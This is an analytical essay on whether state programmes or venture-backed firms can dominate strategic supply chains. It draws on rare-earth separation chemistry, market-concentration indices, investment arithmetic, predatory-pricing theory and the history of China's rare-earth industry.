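# State Programmes and Venture-Backed Firms in Strategic Supply Chains: Rare-Earth Processing and Chip Fabrication

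## Rare-earth refining, chip-making and the claim about state programmes

Rare earths are seventeen metals with very similar chemistry. Their most valuable use is in strong permanent magnets, which go into the motors and generators of cars, wind turbines, factory machines and weapons. In 2024 China produced 91% of the world's refined supply of the four metals that matter most for those magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements* (2026). Venture-backed firms are young companies financed by funds that buy shares and must sell them within about ten years. None holds a comparable position. This contrast has led to the broader claim that state programmes can win dominant positions in strategic inputs and venture-backed firms cannot.

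A state programme is sustained government direction of an industry, through money, protection, purchasing, research or ownership. A strategic input is a material or component whose loss would stop important civilian or military production. A supplier is dominant when its market share is too large for buyers to replace it within a few years.

A single venture-backed firm that dominated an industry of this type would refute the claim as worded. Other findings would weaken it. If many state programmes spent heavily and failed, China's success in rare earths might be luck. If China's share rests mainly on rich ore, low wages or tolerance of pollution, the programme deserves less credit. If ordinary private companies have come to dominate such industries with little state help, the obstacle is the terms of venture capital rather than private ownership. The absence of a venture-backed giant in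 rare earths is weak evidence for the claim, since few such firms may have tried.

### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in rich deposits. They also occur together, so a mine yields many of them at once, in proportions fixed by the geology.

Hard-rock miners crush and mill the ore, then concentrate the rare-earth minerals by flotation, gravity or magnets. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate, removes impurities and usually precipitates a mixed carbonate that can be shipped long distances. Separation then splits the mixture into individual pure oxides. "Refining" and "processing" cover separation and the steps around it. Other plants reduce the oxides to metal, often by passing a current through molten salt, and cast the metal into alloy flakes. Magnet makers mill the flakes to powder, press the powder into shape, heat it until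 the grains fuse, then coat and magnetise the result. Some clay deposits, notably in southern China and Myanmar, need no crushing, because a solution can wash the metals off the clay. These clays are rich in heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, scarcer elements that keep magnets working at high temperature.

China's share rises at each stage from mining to magnets. According to the IEA, in 2024 China accounted for 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of the production of sintered magnets, the pressed and heated type used in most electric cars. Its share of magnet production was about half in 2005. The mining and refining figures cover only neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, so they differ slightly from totals for all seventeen rare-earth metals.

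The refining share has since fallen from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026). The agency projects a share of 70% by 2035 if planned plants open on schedule. A year earlier, *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025) had cited a projection that the share would still exceed 85% in 2040. The familiar figure of "nine tenths" is therefore slightly out of date, though 85% is still a dominant share.

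### Why separation takes so many tanks

Neighbouring rare earths react almost identically, which makes them very hard to separate. Industry separates them by solvent extraction, which Lyon (2016) explains in detail in *Separation of Adjacent Rare Earth Elements Using Solvent Extraction*. A plant stirs a watery solution of mixed rare earths with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a compound that draws rare earths out of the water by binding to them. The extractant binds some rare earths slightly more readily than others. When the stirring stops, the liquids settle into layers, and the ratio of the more readily bound element to its neighbour is slightly higher in the oily layer than in the watery one.

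One round separates very little, so plants repeat it in long rows of mixer-settlers, each with a chamber for stirring and a chamber for settling. The two liquids move through the row in opposite directions. In the extraction section, the oil takes up the preferred element. In the scrubbing section, a somewhat stronger acid washes out unwanted metal that the oil also picked up. In the stripping section, strong acid releases the product from the oil, which goes back to the start.

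Chemists express the extractant's preference for element A over element B as a separation factor:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{A in oil} / \text{A in water}}{\text{B in oil} / \text{B in water}}$$

A factor of 1 means no separation at all. At 1.5, each ideal stage multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.5. Suppose that a plant starts with equal amounts of A and B and wants both products 99.9% pure. At one end of the row there must be 999 parts of A for each part of B, and at the other end 999 parts of B for each part of A. Between the two ends the ratio has to change by a factor of 999 × 999, or about a million. The number of stages is then at least

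$$N = \frac{\ln(999 \times 999)}{\ln(1.5)} = \frac{13.81}{0.405} \approx 34$$

This is the minimum number of stages, because the calculation assumes that every tank reaches perfect equilibrium and that the plant feeds its entire output back into the row. A plant that sells any of its output needs more stages.

A factor of 1.5 is realistic. Turgeon, Boulanger and Bazin (2023), in *Simulation of Solvent Extraction Circuits for the Separation of Rare Earth Elements*, compiled published measurements and found averages of 1.55 for praseodymium over cerium and 1.72 for neodymium over praseodymium. Some pairs are much easier to separate. Samarium over neodymium averages 7.36, for which the same formula gives about seven stages. But the five measurements behind the neodymium-praseodymium average range from 1.17 to 3.2. The formula gives 88 stages for the lowest value and 12 for the highest, so a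 designer with only the published numbers does not know very precisely how many stages to build.

In a laboratory test, Lyon started with a mixture of three parts neodymium to one part praseodymium and reached 99% pure neodymium with twelve scrubbing stages. The ideal minimum for that step is about nine stages at a separation factor of 1.5. The test was easier than the worked example because the feed was already mostly neodymium, the purity target was lower, and the praseodymium could leave the circuit still mixed with neodymium.

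Full plants are far larger. *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports configurations of up to hundreds of stages. The complete plant that Turgeon and colleagues simulated has 536 mixer-settlers in ten circuits, yet it does not separate neodymium from praseodymium. For every tonne of rare-earth oxide in the feed, it uses about 44 tonnes of hydrochloric acid solution and 17 tonnes of caustic soda solution.

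In the same simulation, lanthanum and cerium make up 58% of the plant's output by weight but bring in less than 2% of its revenue at 2021 prices. Neodymium and praseodymium, left unseparated as a product known as NdPr, make up 23% of the weight and 63% of the revenue. Terbium and dysprosium make up 2% of the weight and bring in most of the remaining revenue. The operator cannot produce the valuable elements without the others, so it has to find buyers or storage for thousands of kilograms of cheap oxide every day.

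### What a fab shares with a refinery

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Its machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of the film away and implant impurities that control how the silicon conducts. They repeat such steps hundreds of times over several weeks or months, until the wafer carries billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A small fault at any step can ruin a chip, so much of a fab's profit depends on yield, the proportion of chips that work. Engineers raise yield largely by running the line, finding faults and correcting them.

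Rare-earth refineries and chip plants have much in common as investments. Both require most of the money before the first sale, and their operators gain competence slowly. Turgeon and colleagues note that little public information exists about industrial separation and that few experts can help design a plant. Buyers in both industries have few substitutes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are about a tenth as strong as neodymium magnets.

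Newcomers to refining also pay more than the incumbent. The IEA estimates that, for critical minerals generally, refining projects outside the dominant supplier cost between 20% and over 150% more to build and an average of about 50% more to run.

The differences between the two industries matter just as much for the claim. The world's rare-earth market is worth about $6.4 billion a year, less than the price of one leading-edge fab, while chip sales run to hundreds of billions. A leading chipmaker can pay for its next fab out of profits. A refiner outside China has far less to reinvest, and it sells a commodity whose reference prices come mostly from Chinese agencies. The basic method of rare-earth separation has lasted for decades, so a government that can tolerate years of poor returns may outlast its rivals. Leading chip processes change every two or three years, so a government that has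 paid to catch up must soon spend more to keep up. Success in refining is therefore only modest evidence that the same approach would work in chips.

### Dominance by country and by firm

China's 85% share of refining is a national total that includes every refinery in the country, whoever owns it. ASML and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC are single companies. Comparing China's share with that of one start-up means comparing a country with a firm, and almost any firm, including a state-owned one, would have a smaller share. It would be fairer to compare countries with each other, or to examine how the largest firms in an industry got their money.

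The distinction also affects who can use the position. A government can restrict exports from all the refineries on its territory, even if their owners compete. A company sets its own prices and chooses its customers, but it needs its government's permission to export.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It squares each participant's share of the market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

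$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so large shares count for much more than small ones. Ten equal suppliers score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

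Akimitsu applied the index to the inputs of artificial intelligence, as of July 2026. These include AI accelerators, which are chips for training or running AI models, and high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data quickly. They also include advanced packaging, which joins the two, and gallium, a minor metal that some chips require.

| Input | Unit counted | Largest share | HHI |
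|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Company | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Company | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Company | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Company | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Rare-earth processing | Country | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | Company | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | Country | China, 93% | 8,649 |
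| Gallium production | Country | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | Company | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

Rare-earth processing and advanced packaging both score 8,100, but the packaging score reflects one company's share and the rare-earth score reflects one country's. An index of individual rare-earth refiners would almost certainly be lower. Akimitsu's figures for AI models show how wide the gap can be. The index for frontier models was around 490 in 2025 when calculated by developer. It was about 5,500 in 2026, on provisional data, when calculated by the developer's country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

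The rare-earth score is also based on China's 2024 share of 90%. At the 85% that the IEA reports for 2025, China alone would add about 7,200 to the index, and at 70% it would add 4,900, both far above the antitrust threshold. A high score does not prove that a supplier can raise prices, as Akimitsu acknowledges, since new firms may be able to enter easily or buyers may have bargaining power. For rare earths, price is less of a worry than interrupted supply. They make up less than 1% of a car's value, so a carmaker can absorb a steep price rise but has to stop production if the magnets do not arrive.

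Akimitsu's most useful result for the claim compares stages of the same industry. For rare earths, the country index is 3,394 for reserves in the ground, 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for processing. China has about half the world's reserves, a real advantage, but geology alone would not give it nine tenths of the refining. Akimitsu concludes that the concentration was built up rather than determined by geology, which seems right and removes one rival explanation. But the comparison does not show how much of it came from government policy and how much from cheap labour, lax pollution rules or private firms clustering near their customers.

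### A scale of financing

How long a company's owner can wait for a return, and who absorbs the losses in the meantime, are more useful for sorting these companies than the labels "state" and "private", which are too coarse. State programmes and venture-backed firms are at opposite ends of the range on these criteria.

A state programme can supply patient capital, which is money whose owner accepts low or late returns because the government wants the industry for other reasons. It usually provides much more. *Mapping China's strategy for rare earths dominance* (Hart, 2025) describes how China's national planning commission plans rare-earth investment and sets total export volume. The IEA says the state also provides cheap energy, favourable access to land and research grants, along with mining quotas that only two state-owned groups held by February 2024.

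In a state-supported private firm, private shareholders own most of the company and keep most of the profit, while the government carries some of the risk. The government may lend money, take a minority stake, sign an offtake agreement (a contract to buy the plant's future output) or guarantee a price floor (a promise to pay the difference when the market price falls below a set level).

A listed company without such help raises money from the stock market, lenders and its own profits. Its shareholders can sell to someone else on any trading day, so the company never has to repay them by a fixed date. It is vulnerable in a long slump, when new shares raise little and lenders still want their interest. A venture-backed firm has the least time. Its investors can take large losses on one company if another pays off well, but they need a buyer or a stock-market listing before the fund closes,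 and a refinery may spend most of the fund's ten years getting permits, building and learning to run its circuits.

Companies move along the scale and sometimes occupy two places at once. TSMC began with Taiwanese government money and is now publicly listed. China's Northern Rare Earth is state-controlled and listed in Shanghai. Outside China, the IEA names five notable industrial-scale refiners: Lynas in Malaysia, MP Materials in the United States, Solvay in France, Neo Performance Materials in Estonia and VTRE in Viet Nam. All but VTRE belong to listed companies. In rare earths, then, the main private rivals to the Chinese state groups have been listed companies, some with government backing, and start-ups have played little part.

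## Why a state may build a plant that private investors refuse

A government and a venture fund may agree on every forecast for a plant and still decide differently, because they need different returns. A hypothetical plant that separates NdPr costs $600 million to build and produces 5,000 tonnes a year for 15 years, starting in year 4. Each kilogram costs $60 in cash to make, and the selling price is equally likely to be $110 or $55. The average price is $82.50, so the plant earns an average of $22.50 a kilogram, or $112.5 million a year.

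Investors give less weight to money the later it arrives. Net present value (NPV) captures this by shrinking each year's cash at a discount rate *r*, the yearly return the investor demands, and then subtracting the cost of construction. In millions of dollars, with yearly cash *C*:

$$\text{NPV} = -600 + \sum_{t=4}^{18} \frac{C}{(1+r)^t}$$

A government that borrows cheaply might use a discount rate of 4%, and a large company 10%. A venture investor who expects most investments to fail might use 25%.

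| Discount rate | NPV if the price is $110 or $55 | NPV if the price is certain to be $110 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | +$510m | +$1,870m |
| 10% | +$45m | +$830m |
| 25% | −$380m | −$105m |

Discounted at 25% a year, a dollar earned in year 4 is worth 41 cents today, and a dollar earned in year 18 is worth less than 2 cents. The venture investor would therefore refuse the plant even with a guaranteed $110. With that guarantee the plant returns almost 22% a year, which most other investors would gladly accept.

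### The arithmetic of a fund

A $500 million venture fund could not pay for this plant by itself. It would buy part of a company, and other investors would provide the rest of the money. Venture investors look for companies that could each return a whole fund's capital. If this fund still owned 20% when it sold its stake, the company would have to be worth $2.5 billion to return the $500 million.

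At $110 a kilogram, the plant earns $250 million a year. A buyer paying ten times its yearly cash earnings would value it at $2.5 billion. At the average price, the same buyer would pay $1.1 billion. To triple the fund's capital, the company would have to be worth $7.5 billion, more than the annual sales of the whole rare-earth market. This is possible, because a company can be worth several times its annual sales, but the market leaves little room for it, since the plant's sales at $110 would already be about 9% of the world total.

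The fund's deadline makes the investment even less attractive. If the fund invested on its first day, the plant would have run for seven years by the time the fund closed and produced, on average, about $790 million in cash. The fund's return would depend on finding a buyer confident in the plant's remaining eight years.

None of this is a market failure, since venture funds also stay out of cement works and office towers, and private owners build plenty of both. Defenders of a state programme have to explain why investors content with a 10% return would also hold back. At that rate the plant is barely worth building, so fairly small obstacles could stop it.

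### Security that the owner cannot sell

A refinery outside China makes its country harder to threaten, but no customer pays the owner for that. Kooi (2024) models this gap formally in *Power and Resilience*. In the model, governments bargain knowing that talks may end in conflict, and a country that would lose less from a conflict can concede less to avoid it. How much it would lose depends largely on private investment, which determines, for instance, how many chips the country can make when imports stop. The investor earns the ordinary return on the plant but no share of the better bargain the country gets. Kooi calls this a missing market for power, and it leads firms to build less than the country needs.

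The case for state help depends on more than an asset's importance. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) rates an asset by multiplying three factors: its importance, how far firms or individual military services neglect its wider effects, and how far those effects favour one country over its rivals. Machine guns and various missiles matter in war but score low because existing suppliers readily provide them.

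To illustrate the neglected benefit with invented figures, suppose that a cut-off of magnets would cost a country $20 billion, that it has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and that the plant would prevent a tenth of the damage. The expected benefit is $100 million a year, nearly as much as the plant's expected cash. The owner would collect some of it, since prices would jump in a cut-off, but most would go to carmakers, their workers and the armed forces. If the government paid the owner the full $100 million every year of production, the plant's value at 10% would rise from $45 million to about $615 million, which would be enough for a patient company. At the venture fund's 25%, the value would still be about −$180 million, so the fund would still refuse.

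The assumed damage is open to dispute. Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang (2026), in *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?*, point out that critical minerals make up about 1% of American imports, against 15–20% for petroleum in the late 1970s. According to The New Atlantis' *Power Metals* (2022), the import bill for rare earths alone was no more than $160 million in 2021, roughly the cost of two F-35 fighters. But that figure leaves out the rare earths inside imported magnets, motors and finished goods, and the loss if supplies stop could be large even when the import bill is small.

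A harder objection is that buyers could pay for a secure supply themselves. Carmakers could easily afford it. Parsons and colleagues cite an estimate that an electric car contains less than $100 of rare earths. Yet S&P Global's *State intervention needed to reshape rare earths market* (2026) describes buyers as unwilling to pay more for an alternative supply. Each may hope that others will keep the alternative supplier in business. Carmakers may also have judged the risk small, in which case a government ought to explain what it knows that they do not.

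If the concern is a lack of capacity, Kooi recommends subsidising investment in it directly instead of protecting it with tariffs. Much of that spending is insurance. ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod* says it means paying to keep factories ready and workers trained for a war that may never come, which no democracy likes doing. A refinery is hard to keep in reserve like this because its staff learn the work by running it.

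### Learning and waiting

Economists often describe such learning with a curve on which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

$$c(Q) = c_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *Q* is the plant's total output so far, and *c*₀ is the cost when that total was *Q*₀. If *b* is 0.152, each doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by 10%. A plant whose cost was $60 a kilogram after its first 5,000 tonnes would reach $54 after 10,000 tonnes and about $40 after 75,000, its lifetime output in the example.

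If a company keeps what it learns in its early years to itself, later profits can repay its early losses, and a patient private investor can finance the wait. If its engineers take that knowledge to competitors, the competitors get for free what the first company paid for, so every company has a reason to let another go first. But secrecy also protects experienced Chinese refiners from newcomers. A government subsidy can pay for the costly early years in either case, though some of the benefit may go to foreign companies.

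However, a state that must step in may still fail to catch up, because funding does not quickly give firms experience. Ding and Dafoe give the example of aircraft engines, where Chinese defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support, because of high research costs and steep learning curves.

Mines, refineries and magnet makers also wait for each other. Suppose a refinery needs both a mine and a magnet plant to open on time to succeed, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so. The refinery's chance of success is then 49%, before counting its own risks. The same calculation applies to the mine and the magnet plant. Rauh (2026), in *Supply Chains, National Security, and the Limits of Industrial Policy*, notes that the United States, the second-largest miner of rare earths, sends over 95% of its ore to China for processing.

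Rauh blames regulation for the missing refineries, not geology or finance, and would start by speeding up permits. But he in effect admits that faster permits alone would not be enough, because he also wants the Defense Department to sign long-term purchase contracts, so that private refiners are certain enough of demand to justify billion-dollar investments.

Private firms can solve this problem more easily than the others, by signing long contracts or owning several stages. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the American government, predicts in Hyperdimensional's *Tough Rocks* (2025) that successful companies will have to combine most or all of the stages from mine to magnet. But a company that does this must spend much more before its first sale.

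### An incumbent that can flood the market

A newcomer must also consider what the incumbent will do when the plant opens. Economists call a price cut predatory when it is profitable only because it drives out, disciplines or discourages a rival. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, doubted that such cuts were ever sensible. He went through the record of the 1911 antitrust case against Standard Oil and found little evidence for the legend that the company had ruined rival refiners by underselling them. He found that it had bought 123 refineries instead.

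He reasoned that the bigger seller loses more in a price war. A company with 75% of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals combined and, if costs are equal, loses about three times as much. At China's 85% share of refining, the ratio would be almost six. The rivals can close temporarily and reopen when prices recover, or someone else can buy their plants and reopen them. Buying the rivals out costs less than a price war and brings monopoly profits at once.

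*Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, replies that McGee's argument requires unusually well-informed investors. Lenders normally discipline a borrower by threatening to withdraw when profits fall. They cannot tell whether an incumbent's dumping or bad management caused the fall, and they cannot write an enforceable contract that depends on the cause. So they cut the borrower off when it needs money most. The visible failure of one newcomer also deters others. The paper cites a study that found predation in 27 of 40 litigated cases, while an earlier study had found attempts in only seven of 23. Neither figure is a good guide to how common predation is in markets generally, since most price wars never reach a court.

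Two of McGee's assumptions also fit rare earths poorly. A Chinese group cannot buy an American refinery if the American government forbids the sale. And a closed refinery is hard to reopen once its staff have left; McGee himself wrote that skilled people can take much longer to replace than equipment.

Most importantly, his predator is a company that wants profit, and a state may want leverage as well. Flooding the market then makes sense if

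$$L < p\,(M + V)$$

where *L* is the money lost on cheap sales, *p* the chance that they keep the rival out, *M* the extra profit afterwards and *V* the value the state places on its hold over foreign buyers. McGee's case is that *M* alone will rarely cover *L*. A large enough *V* reverses his conclusion. *L* may also be smaller than it looks from the refiners' accounts. China makes most of the world's magnets, so cheap oxide mainly moves money from Chinese refiners to Chinese magnet makers, and the country loses only on what it exports.

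*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) gives a reason why *V* could be large. In the model, a state's power over buyers rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an input's entire supply, so the last few rivals are the most valuable ones to eliminate. The same result implies that importers can gain a lot of security from a modest second source.

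The incumbent may be able to deter investment without selling anything cheaply. If investors in the example put the chance of the $55 price at 53% instead of 50%, the plant would be worth nothing at a 10% rate. A reputation for flooding the market could easily shift their expectations by that much.

Whether China has behaved this way is disputed. A 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP alleges that Beijing has held rare-earth prices down since March 2022 to keep Western companies out. It notes that prices fell immediately after two government meetings. This is weak evidence, since prices often fall after a spike and the committee has a political case to make. Parsons and colleagues describe a cartel that has mostly restricted supply to raise prices, as any near-monopolist would. The two accounts are compatible if China restricts supply in some years and floods the market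 in others, as the op-ed *Antidumping duties can blunt China's playbook* argues. Whatever the motive, such swings are a problem for an investor deciding whether to spend $600 million.

### High prices and slow plants

Parsons and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from high prices. OPEC's attempts to control the oil market in the 1970s led buyers to conserve oil and new producers to drill for it. Parsons and colleagues expect the same in critical minerals, largely with or without government help, and consider subsidies mostly unnecessary outside narrow military uses. But the comparison with oil favours their argument, because a much larger market attracts far more private investment. The United States alone imported $264 billion of petroleum products in 2005, about forty times the yearly value of the world's rare-earth market.

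Ball shares much of their optimism. He writes that "supply is elastic", meaning that producers respond to sudden demand faster than officials expect. His example is face masks, which were scarce in early 2020 and plentiful within months. Yet he says the private sector cannot solve the rare-earth problem alone, and he asks for government price floors.

These positions can be reconciled. High prices attract investment if investors expect them to last long enough. A mask maker needs them for only a few months, but the example refinery sells nothing for more than three years and then needs good prices for another fifteen. Ball himself expects China to adjust its enforcement of export controls to weaken the response. A price floor gives investors reason to believe that high prices will last, so those prices can attract investment in the ordinary way.

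Ball is much less keen on governments buying shares. He thinks state ownership creates an unofficial national champion and crowds out newcomers with better ideas, while grants, loans and price support carry less of that risk. His position therefore differs from the claim that state programmes succeed where private companies cannot. He wants the state to steady the price and leave the choice of technology and company open.

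### Who bears the risk at 4%

The government's advantage in the example comes entirely from its low discount rate, which has to be justified. Suppose the price stays either high or low for the plant's whole life. The +$510 million is then the average of a gain of about $1.87 billion and a loss of about $850 million, if the government keeps the plant running at a loss. Taxpayers would bear that loss, and using a 4% rate does not make it less likely.

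The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that this transfer can make the cost of risk negligible. Split among 100 million taxpayers, the loss comes to about $8.50 each, too little for anyone to need compensation for bearing the risk. The government can then judge the project on its average result.

Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, stress that the argument holds only if the project's returns are independent of people's other income and each person's share shrinks as the population grows. Returns in basic industries tend to follow national income, which violates the first condition. Public goods such as defence violate the second, because neither each person's benefit nor the uncertainty about it shrinks when more people share the good. Once Foldes and Rees add ordinary taxes and public spending to the model, the theorem holds only in "extremely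 restricted" circumstances.

*The welfare cost of ignoring the beta* (Gollier, 2023) estimates the harm from ignoring the first condition. A project's beta measures how strongly its benefits rise and fall with the economy. Benefits that arrive mainly in good times should be discounted at a higher rate than benefits that arrive mainly in bad times. In Gollier's calibrated model, using a single rate for all projects does as much harm as permanently cutting consumption by between 15% and 45%, though the size depends heavily on the model's assumptions about rare disasters. Most governments make this mistake, and only France requires a rate that varies with each project's risk.

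A refinery has benefits of both kinds. Its sales rise and fall with demand for cars and machines, so they should be discounted at more than the risk-free rate. Its security value comes during a cut-off, when the rest of the economy is suffering, so it should be discounted at a lower rate. Gollier makes the same point about strategic petroleum reserves, which a single rate undervalues. The +$510 million therefore overstates the plant's value as a business and leaves out its value as insurance. That insurance value is a stronger argument for building the plant than the government's cheap borrowing.

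A price floor divides the risk differently. With a floor of $110, the level the American government promised MP Materials in 2025, the plant is worth about $830 million to its private owner at a 10% discount rate. The government pays nothing in a good year and $275 million in a bad one. Its expected payments, discounted at 4%, come to about $1.36 billion, more than twice the cost of building the plant. In this example, $110 seems to be more than the owner needs, since a fixed price of $81 would provide a 10% return.

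### How governments get it wrong

A government cannot easily tell when a price floor is too high, because the owner knows the plant's true costs and has an incentive to overstate them. An excessive floor also weakens the pressure to control costs. With the $110 floor, cash costs in the example could rise from $60 to $89 a kilogram before the owner earned less than 10%. Economists call a budget soft when managers expect public money to cover their overruns. State-owned plants have the same problem, and the one in the example could absorb a smaller increase in costs. A rise from $60 to $70 would eliminate almost all of the +$510 million. The case for public construction therefore depends on the state running the plant nearly as well as a private company would.

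A second danger is capture, because industries have a reason to claim that they are strategic once national security can justify public support. Rauh would require the Defense Department to certify a direct link to security before the government imposes a national-security tariff, and lists kitchen cabinets, softwood lumber and patio chairs among the goods that fail a reasonable test. Rare-earth magnets for guidance systems pass easily. Lobbying can influence even technical rules, as Gollier suggests with anecdotes of French industries that pressed for a return to a single discount rate. Norway abandoned its risk-based rates after a 2012 report warned that room for judgement let interested parties influence the results.

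A state must also choose whom to support. Quah (2025) suggests that governments can reduce the criticism that they are "picking winners" by supporting an entire industry and letting competition remove its weaker firms. This works better where many firms can compete. If one plant accounts for 9% of the world market, a medium-sized country that supports its rare-earth industry may be supporting a single company.

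A low borrowing rate does not by itself make a state a patient investor. The example plant has a life of 18 years, and an American president may leave office after four. The Baker Institute (2026) sensibly proposes placing a separate pricing system for critical minerals in a joint body of allied countries, so that the system would outlast any one government.

### What companies could do without a fund's deadline

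Large corporations and listed companies can wait longer for a return than a venture fund can. A diversified mining company could pay for the plant out of profits and wait ten years to be repaid. A carmaker or magnet maker could do the same and count a secure supply as part of the return. Any of these companies could keep what it learned from early production inside the company and own more than one stage of the supply chain.

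The example plant's average of $112.5 million a year is too little to interest the managers of a company that could easily spare $600 million. A small listed refiner would be risking its survival on the same plant, and half the time the price will not cover the plant's cash costs. Mining and refining companies told the House committee that uncertain prices had made it harder to raise private money. Sloustcher, testifying for MP Materials, likewise said that distorted prices had deprived market-based competitors of investment. Companies seeking public support would say so in any case, but the example supports them, because at 10% the plant goes from marginal to very profitable when someone else takes the risk of low prices.

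The government may not have to take on all of the risk. Gracelin Baskaran of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by S&P Global, says that even modest public funding can attract private investors because it shows that the government has something at stake. A company with a credible partial guarantee and no fund deadline to meet might therefore build the plant that a venture fund refuses, and the state would not need to own it.

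## How China came to refine most of the world's rare earths

China came to dominate the rare-earth industry in the 1990s, before it had production quotas. Hundreds of mines and refineries competed, many of them private and some illegal. Two state-owned groups now hold all the quotas. Central planners, local officials and private owners all contributed to China's position, so how much credit the state programme deserves depends on what each of them did and when.

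China began exporting rare earths in 1973 but had sold only about 150 tonnes abroad by the end of 1978. In 1975 the central government created the National Rare Earth Development and Application Leading Group to oversee the industry. For the next fifteen years its policy was mainly to expand mining and earn foreign currency. From 1985 exporters could reclaim domestic taxes, at 13% for ores and 17% for metals. Many countries refund such taxes on exports, so Chinese exporters gained less of an advantage than these rates suggest, but output nearly doubled in five years.

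Policy became more restrictive in the early 1990s. Foreign companies needed central approval for any investment and had limited access to mining and separation. In 1991 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared the southern clay deposits a protected resource and barred private firms from mining or refining them. The government also suspended many mining licences, and output quadrupled over the next seven years.

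China then introduced export quotas in 1999, production quotas in 2006 and export taxes in 2007. Ministry notices show that the export quotas began in 1999, though some accounts date them from 2006.

| Period | Main central policies | Output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1990 | Leading group, tax refunds for exporters | 8,500 t in 1985, 16,500 t in 1990 | 21% in 1985 |
| 1991–1998 | Limits on foreign and private firms, refunds continue | 16,150 t in 1991, 65,000 t in 1998 | 33% in 1991, 85% in 1998 |
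| 1999–2009 | Export quotas, production quotas, export taxes | Growth of 9% a year to 2005, then 2% | 97% from 2005 |
| 2010–2015 | Tighter quotas, raids on illegal mines | Quota of 89,200 t in 2010 | 97% until 2011 |
| 2016–2018 | Six state-controlled groups | Quota of 140,000 t planned for 2020 | 83% in 2016, 71% in 2018 |

These figures are for recorded mine output, measured as oxide. By these figures, the rest of the world mined about 33,000 tonnes in 1991 and about 11,000 in 1998. If foreign output had stayed at 33,000 tonnes, China's share in 1998 would have been about two thirds instead of 85%. Most of the rise in China's share therefore came from growth in its own output. The rest came from the decline abroad, though cheap Chinese exports caused some of that decline.

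### A military order and a way to design plants

China's method of separating rare earths began in 1972, when the military asked Xu Guangxian, a chemist at Peking University, to separate neodymium from praseodymium. The military wanted pure neodymium for laser research, and foreign suppliers would not sell any. According to Xu's account in *Rare Earth Research and Industry in China* (Zhu, Ye and Huang, 2014), the French company Rhône-Poulenc had the best process in the world, but it asked a high price and wanted to buy all the output and sell it under its own brand.

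Xu's group started instead from a method that the US Bureau of Mines had abandoned and declassified. In this method, a compound added to the water held on to one element while the oil drew out the other. The American researchers had reached only 85% purity and concluded that repeating the step was useless. Xu's group found that after one round, the compound could hold all the rare earths left in the water, so nothing more moved into the oil. The group changed the chemistry so that both liquids carried rare earths at every stage and could keep exchanging them. It tested the process in 1974 at a plant in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, and eventually reached 99.9% purity.

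A more valuable result was a theory for designing the whole row of tanks. With the existing theory, engineers could predict how many stages a separation needed but not how fast the feed, the oil and the acid should flow. They guessed the flows and tested them by hand in two or three hundred glass funnels. They shook each funnel for about ten minutes, let the liquids settle, passed them along and started again, in three shifts a day for months. If the product was not pure enough, they changed the flows and repeated the test. A full set of experiments took dozens of technicians about a year and a half, according to *XU Guangxian* (Xin, 2009).

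Xu noticed that in a working row the total amount of rare earths in each liquid hardly changes from tank to tank, even though the proportions of the elements do. He therefore treated the ratio between the two totals, the mixed extraction ratio $E_m$, as constant within each section. The flows then follow from simple bookkeeping. Let *F* be the rare earths in the feed, *S* the rare earths that the oil carries along the row, and *W* the part of *S* that the scrubbing acid sends back into the water, all in kilograms an hour:

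$$E_m = \frac{S}{W+F} \;\text{ (extraction)} \qquad E'_m = \frac{S}{W} \;\text{ (scrubbing)}$$

Suppose 100 kg enters every hour and 60 kg should leave with the oil. If the oil carries 200 kg, the acid must carry 140 kg back, and the two ratios are 0.83 and 1.43. A designer can use these ratios, the separation factor and the purity targets to calculate the number of tanks in each section. A larger *S* means fewer tanks but more acid and alkali, and the designer can compare the costs on paper.

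Xu derived more than a hundred formulas of this type. He adapted a graphical way of counting stages from oil distillation, which he had studied at Columbia University, and a mathematician wrote a program that could handle ten or more elements at once. Yan Chunhua, a former student of Xu's, told Xin that after that, designing a complete production process took no more than a week. Yan admired Xu, and his estimate covers only the design, but even a much smaller saving would have mattered in China, where the mix of elements varies greatly between deposits. Xu recalled that Rhône-Poulenc needed more than a year to adjust its plant to each new ore.

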